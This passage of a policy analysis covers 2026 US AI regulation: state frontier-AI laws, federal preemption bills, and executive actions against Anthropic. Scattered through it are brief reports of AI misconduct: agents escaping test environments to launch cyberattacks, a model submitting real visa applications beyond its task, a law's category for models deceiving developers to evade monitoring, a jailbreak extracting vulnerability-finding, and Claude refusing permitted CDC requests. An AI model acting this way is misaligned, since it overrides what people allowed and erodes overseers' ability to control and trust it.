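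The audit requirement probably survived partly because it is modest and partly because developers wanted large states to have matching laws. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its published framework and the law's other requirements, but not whether the framework is adequate. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for similar state laws becoming a national standard in practice, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company with that goal had a reason to accept an Illinois law with one clause it disliked. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

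The two developers' endorsements are the most visible difference from California, but they may not be the reason for the audit. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, in a letter describing a version that no longer contained audits, and nobody knows whether its support would have kept them in the bill.

Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, is a simpler test of a trade group's power. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March 2026 and on 7 May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. CCIA had also opposed SB 53 and SB 315, and both became law. It could not block any of the three bills, but it may still have influenced their content.

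### The texts compared

The three laws cover much the same companies and let developers decide whether to release a model. They differ mainly on audits, whistleblowers, reporting deadlines and penalties for repeat violations.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) |
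|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations that have spent over $100 million on training computation; some distilled models | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| **Can the state stop a dangerous release?** | Yes | No | Yes | No; developers must file a disclosure statement but need no approval | No; developers must file a disclosure statement but need no approval |
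| **Independent audits** | Yearly | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | None in the bill | None in the law | Yes |
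| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

### Who removed New York's ban on dangerous releases?

The legislature's version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The final law has no such ban and does not mention injunctions. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it may release the model whatever the results.

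The change came from Hochul, whose draft left out the ban. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was reasonable, since a developer cannot be sure in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable. But courts apply similarly vague standards to careless drivers and manufacturers, and legislators could have defined "unreasonable" instead of deleting the ban.

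Whether companies persuaded Hochul is much less certain. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. The super PAC Leading the Future released an ad attacking Bores the same week Hochul's proposal became public. One anonymous source who had seen the proposal had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her.

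That is a guess based on timing, and other evidence weighs against it. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Lapowsky's sources said that her proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry's lobbying group, had asked, and that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Hochul's office denied that donations affected her decisions. President Trump was threatening that week to override state AI laws, which gave her another reason to copy a law that some people were already proposing as a national standard.

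### How a narrower definition spread

New York's legislators won the 72-hour reporting deadline but lost much of their definition of what developers have to report. In the bill they passed, incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

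Under the final law, a developer must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The earlier text would have required the developer to report a theft within 72 hours even if nobody was injured, provided that the theft increased the risk of catastrophe.

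The difference could matter for events like those Kalkar and colleagues describe from 2026, when AI agents illegally hacked into government data. A break-in would fall outside the definition if it injured nobody, caused no catastrophic damage and did not involve deceiving the developer.

This narrowing began in California. One of the 13 changes of 5 September 2025 limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. CCIA and its allies had complained about incident reporting in a letter that July, but the complaint they later repeated was about the deadline, not the definition, so the overlap in subject and timing is weak evidence that they obtained the change. Hochul then used SB 53 as the base for New York's law, and Illinois adopted almost the same definition. California's concession was already in the template, so industry did not have to win it again in either state.

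### Did the bargains weaken the laws or make them possible?

On a pessimistic reading, bargaining removed the duties most likely to change what companies do. None of the three laws lets a state stop a dangerous release. Developers have to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that promises to withhold a dangerous model faces a penalty if it releases the model anyway. But each company chooses what to promise, and in New York and Illinois it can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. One of Lapowsky's sources thought Hochul signing her own version was little different from vetoing the bill, because large developers already had the same duties in California.

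The more favourable reading is that SB 53 gave other states a law to build on, while the stronger duties in SB 1047 never took effect. New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added audits. Bores said that New York had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

The favourable reading is right about audits and deadlines, but later states have mostly added duties to provide information. None has restored the ban on dangerous releases or the broader definition of an incident. The pessimistic reading holds only if stronger bills could have become law. Newsom's veto suggests that they could not have in California. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto in New York too, but her threat was part of the bargaining, and nobody can know whether she would have vetoed a bill that both chambers had passed.

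The effect of the duties that survived bargaining depends on enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed about what the framework meant. Watchdogs can make such accusations because the frameworks are public, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. The Assembly's analysts expected enforcement staff to cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would pay for a very small team.

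Outsiders will find incidents harder to follow because the states will publish only anonymized summaries. The first summaries are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

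## Can the US federal government displace state AI laws?

Congress can override the California, New York and Illinois laws because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states. Developers would then no longer have to follow them. Even if a federal law doesn't say that it overrides state law, courts set aside a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

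A president cannot displace state AI laws on his own. He can order federal agencies to sue states, and an agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has given it the authority. But an agency that sues must show that the state law violates an existing federal statute or the Constitution, and without a comprehensive federal AI statute, there is little federal law for state AI laws to conflict with.

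### Two failures in Congress

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium after state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

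That November, President Trump asked House Republicans to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

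### What the executive tried instead

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general's memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), allows the task force to argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument is hard to win, because courts mostly accept it when a state favours its own businesses over outsiders. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.

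The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for whatever is left of their federal broadband grants after they have paid for new networks. A state that gives up the money keeps its law, so this isn't preemption. The condition may also be unlawful, because Congress holds the power to attach conditions to federal grants, and officials would have to show that the broadband statute allows this one.

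In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

In a policy statement proposed in July, the FTC argued that complying with a state AI law could violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC assumed that people expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that steers the answers towards some other goal may be deceiving its customers, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains. The FTC (2026) concluded that a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

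The digital-rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has left alone, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the statement targets companies that pursue undisclosed objectives. If so, a company could obey both state and federal law by telling users what it had adjusted, and there would be no conflict to justify preemption. The statement would only be guidance, and it was still a proposal in late November. Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would hardly affect the frontier laws, which do not require developers to change their models' outputs.

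### Did lawsuits change Colorado's law?

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that high-risk AI systems did not discriminate, for example against job applicants. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect, claiming among other things that it forced developers to promote the state's views on racial justice. The Justice Department joined on 24 April. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to take account of race and sex, and by exempting discrimination intended to increase diversity. Winning on that ground would not help the federal government against California's SB 53, which does not address discrimination.

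Colorado's attorney general quickly agreed to pause enforcement, and a judge approved the pause on 27 April. Under the order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he may not begin enforcement or an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not make that request until the state has finished writing its detailed rules. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

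On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the original act, and in mid-November the docket still showed no ruling on xAI's claims.

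Colorado would have rewritten its AI act without the lawsuits, although the timing suggests that they prompted the rewrite. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024. ArcaMax reported that legislators had already delayed the act and were preparing their third attempt to rewrite it when the Justice Department joined the case. Both the technology industry and groups that wanted AI regulation had criticised the act. The lawsuits may have strengthened the legislators who wanted to cut the most. Their clearer effect was the pause, which xAI and the Justice Department obtained without having to win an argument in court.

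Federal pressure did not deter some states from passing or defending AI laws. Connecticut and Illinois passed theirs after the executive order. Minnesota went to court to defend its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images after xAI challenged it under the First Amendment. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

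### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived preemption with a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years in exchange for federal duties on large developers. Two technology trade groups supported it. Unions and consumer groups objected to the preemption, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

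*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties begin when a developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This would cover the start-ups with large investments and little revenue that are exempt from most of New York's law.

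The bill is stronger than the state laws in other ways too. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California leaves to developers. Theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Unlike any of the three states, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

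In return, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no expiry date.

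States could argue in court that the word "new" exempts laws already in force, though the bill also forbids them to "enforce" barred obligations and its sponsors clearly meant it to cover existing laws. Section 9(b) protects every AI developer, however small, while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state therefore could not require safety audits from a developer just below the 10^26 threshold, and the federal government would not require them. The three barred subjects do not include whistleblower protection, so California's and Illinois's rules on it would probably survive.

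Savings clauses, which list what a preemption clause leaves alone, protect four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for businesses and people who use AI
- protections for children
- rules for the state's own purchases and use of AI

The first of these would probably protect lawsuits like those that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks.

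On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change section 9 from a maximum standard to a minimum one, so stricter state laws would survive. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without him.

### A stricter audit rule under each version

Suppose Corrin, a mid-sized developer, has had $2 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI development over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, Corrin needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Norland, a hypothetical US state, passes a law that also requires the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The federal bill reserves that kind of assessment for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

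The June draft would probably have suspended Norland's law for three years. Norland could then have enforced it unless Congress renewed the freeze.

Under the July bill, Norland could not enforce its law at all, because outside auditing is one of the barred subjects. The state would lose its say over what the auditor examines. Its attorney general could still opt in to receive Corrin's federal audit report and sue for breaches of the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

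Under Trahan's floor, Norland's law would survive because it requires everything the federal audit does and more. A Norland law that required an adequacy review only every two years would be a harder case, because it would be stricter in substance but more lenient in timing. A court could compare the two laws duty by duty, leaving Corrin subject to both the yearly federal audit and Norland's review, or it could compare them as a whole and set aside Norland's. Trahan's outline does not specify who would decide, or how.

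### One rulebook or many

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies, and may drive some services out of a state. For example, he said, some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warns that a patchwork of fifty laws would make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

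CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. The estimate therefore assumes that state laws considerably slow businesses' adoption of AI and that faster adoption would make the economy larger. CCIA chose its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law.

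Even if the estimate were right, it would have little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only a narrow group of safety rules. The bill also would not solve Schruers's problem with age-verification rules, because it expressly lets states keep them. The patchwork facing frontier developers is still small, because the three state laws are very similar.

One argument for state authority is that states have acted on AI while Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, says that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". On 24 September, nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI without preempting state laws (Steele, 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*).

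The two camps are closer on catastrophic risk than their slogans suggest. Fiefia would leave risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and these would include AI-enabled cyberattacks. Yet his Utah bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and section 9(b) would bar both requirements where they concern catastrophic risk. States have a good reason to keep the power to impose them until a federal law is working, because otherwise developers could be freed from state requirements before the federal regulator has any staff.

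A federal floor would address that concern but not make the rules uniform, because states could still set stricter ones. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections so that states have less reason to add their own. He would leave any direct conflicts to the courts.

### After the midterms

The Democratic majorities make a ceiling much less likely. Democrats will control committees and the House timetable from January. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Trahan can introduce her own version. Obernolte said in September that the original bills could be combined for a floor vote in December, probably the last chance for his version.

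Trump could veto a federal floor because it would provide none of the uniformity his executive order demanded. Overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. When they spoke on 1 December, Schruers, Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, although Schruers thought Congress would make some progress.

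A veto would leave the state laws in force, because only a statute could displace them wholesale. It would also leave Trump's executive order, the task force and the FTC's proposal in place, so states would still face lawsuits and threats to their broadband funding. More states may now be willing to take that risk, because Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more states.

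## Can the US executive direct an AI developer without a new law?

The president has more power over AI developers than over state AI laws, because he can act against developers through statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. His administration did this to Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March it moved to cut Anthropic off from federal business because the company would not lift two limits on military use of its model, Claude. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two new models, and the company switched the models off for everyone.

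The statutes cover only parts of a developer's business. Export-control law governs who may receive a technology, and procurement law governs what the government and its contractors buy. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. None of these laws gives officials general authority over how a company trains or tests its models.

### Export controls

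The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also tell a single company by letter that a named product now needs a licence, without telling the public or inviting comments. Nvidia learned this way in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China.

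The rules also apply inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a citizen of another country, the law treats this as an export to that country, called a "deemed export". Colleagues with US permanent residence are exempt.

Companies have few ways to challenge an export order in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law judges normally use to strike down arbitrary or badly explained agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order exceeds the 2018 act or violates the Constitution. In a 2000 dispute over exports of encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It is unclear whether renting out access to a trained model would get the same protection.

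### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, days earlier. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous uses, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed, according to National Law Review.

At 5:21 pm on a Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Mint reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours the company had disabled both models for all customers, saying it had no other way to ensure compliance. Many customers build Claude into their own software, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone whose requests reached the models.

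The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a user could get the model to find security flaws in a body of code, which is useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

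Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received no detailed written explanation. It argued that the jailbreak worked only in narrow circumstances and exposed fairly minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

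If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little to hinder attackers. Officials may have known of something worse that they could not describe, but outsiders had no way to check.

Export law was a poor fit for the problem because the order applied only to foreigners, and a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified every user's nationality could have obeyed the order and kept selling the same flawed model to Americans.

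It is also debatable whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the customer receives answers while the model stays on the company's servers. The Commerce Department has generally told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely does not export the software. The government could reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology.

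Access returned about 18 days later, which left little time for a court to settle the question. In Anthropic's separate lawsuit against the Pentagon, the first ruling took 17 days, even though the judge treated the case as an emergency.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests.

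The act works best when the government wants something that a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down an order for an item it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could therefore argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a different product, or that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government would have a good answer if the restrictions were only in the contract, because it would be asking for the same software with some contract terms removed. Its case would be weaker if the company had to retrain the model.

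Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to testing these arguments in February 2026, when he threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these terms. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

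That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to agree by 5 pm on the 27th. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government couldn't do without it. Some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply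 Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies began blocking Claude the same day.

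Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, afterwards wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and the formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

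### The two lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, the government typically reserves the designation power for foreign adversaries.

The first statute, section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The defence secretary must first decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief. The statute does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or stop contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

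Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. It had also backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems.

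Lin also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, and the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Michael had written in his own memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin added that the Pentagon could choose its own AI suppliers.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, has a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read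 "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, even without a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. He rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly given the company its reasons and a chance to contest them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

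The two courts could reach opposite results on the statutes because the wording differs. Their disagreement about speech is harder to reconcile because both considered the same events. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years, and the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the contract term, which fits Katsas's explanation. A failed negotiation would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but only Lin's explanation shows why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

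Katsas's practical worry has some basis. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, which has more safeguards than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests every new model before using it, but no test can cover every instruction that soldiers might give in a war. The Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by choosing another supplier, without declaring Anthropic a threat.

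### What still applies to Anthropic

Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises contractors that they may have to report any use of Anthropic's products in federal work, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. It is less clear whether these requirements cover general office use.

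Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

The outcome could also affect other suppliers. The same lawyers ask whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk for warning the government that it will cut off service over unpaid bills. TechNet and CCIA, two trade groups that had opposed state laws Anthropic supported, joined a brief backing the company.

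CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic still kept fighting. The Pentagon lost a supplier it had praised and did not get the contract term it wanted from Anthropic, though it may have got more from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, but the two had presumably been negotiating before it.

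### The FTC inquiry

The FTC can investigate AI developers under its general power to police unfair and deceptive business practices. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

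On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports, citing Axios, that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. Officials could therefore see internal records that the state laws on frontier AI mostly leave with the developer.

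The FTC has less power to act on what it finds. It could act if a company misled customers about safety or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. A developer that ran a reckless experiment, described it honestly and injured no consumer would probably have broken no law that the FTC enforces. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

The FTC can negotiate a settlement with a company that lasts for 20 years and fine the company for breaching it. Such a settlement required Facebook to accept regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require yearly safety audits, which makes the FTC the most likely source of lasting duties under existing law. But the duties would bind only the company that settled, and only after the FTC had found grounds for a complaint against it.

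### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, as vice chairs.

Its first case came within days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and that when the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on the State Department's website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

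The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents and fix them. It called this a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

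No statute backs the demand. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under its charter, the task force will examine whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches, which suggests that they don't have one now. The task force adopted the charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report to Trump. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, and the guidance on incidents that three federal agencies published the next day is voluntary.

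Companies may still comply, because officials on the task force control powers that do have legal force. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic in June has a reason to respond to Clayton's requests. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force also offered an incentive in November, urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its news page is a weak source.

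Michael is designing the reporting system. His memo called Anthropic a "hostile party", and after the D.C. Circuit ruled, he wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. The company might reasonably hesitate to send him a frank account of its next failure.

The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it will absorb the work of the group created to challenge state AI laws. The task force can prosecute fraud or hacking, for example, but cannot create new duties for developers.

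### Is this a good way to direct AI developers?

The best defence of these powers is that officials can use them now. In June the Commerce Department got two of the world's most capable models taken offline within hours, whereas none of the state laws on frontier AI lets officials stop a dangerous release. If the government learned that a new model could help someone shut down a power grid, few people would want it to wait for legislation. Officials may also hold secret intelligence that they cannot publish before acting.

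A separate argument about military purchases is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in April when it refused to suspend the designation during a war. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon choose its suppliers, but not for letting it punish a supplier that refuses.

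In both cases the government acted so quickly that it had not yet explained what the company should have done. In March it penalised Anthropic for a model with too many restrictions, and in June it stopped one whose restrictions were too easy to evade. Those positions are compatible, since soldiers and anonymous members of the public need different safeguards. But another developer could not have worked out from either case how to avoid similar action.

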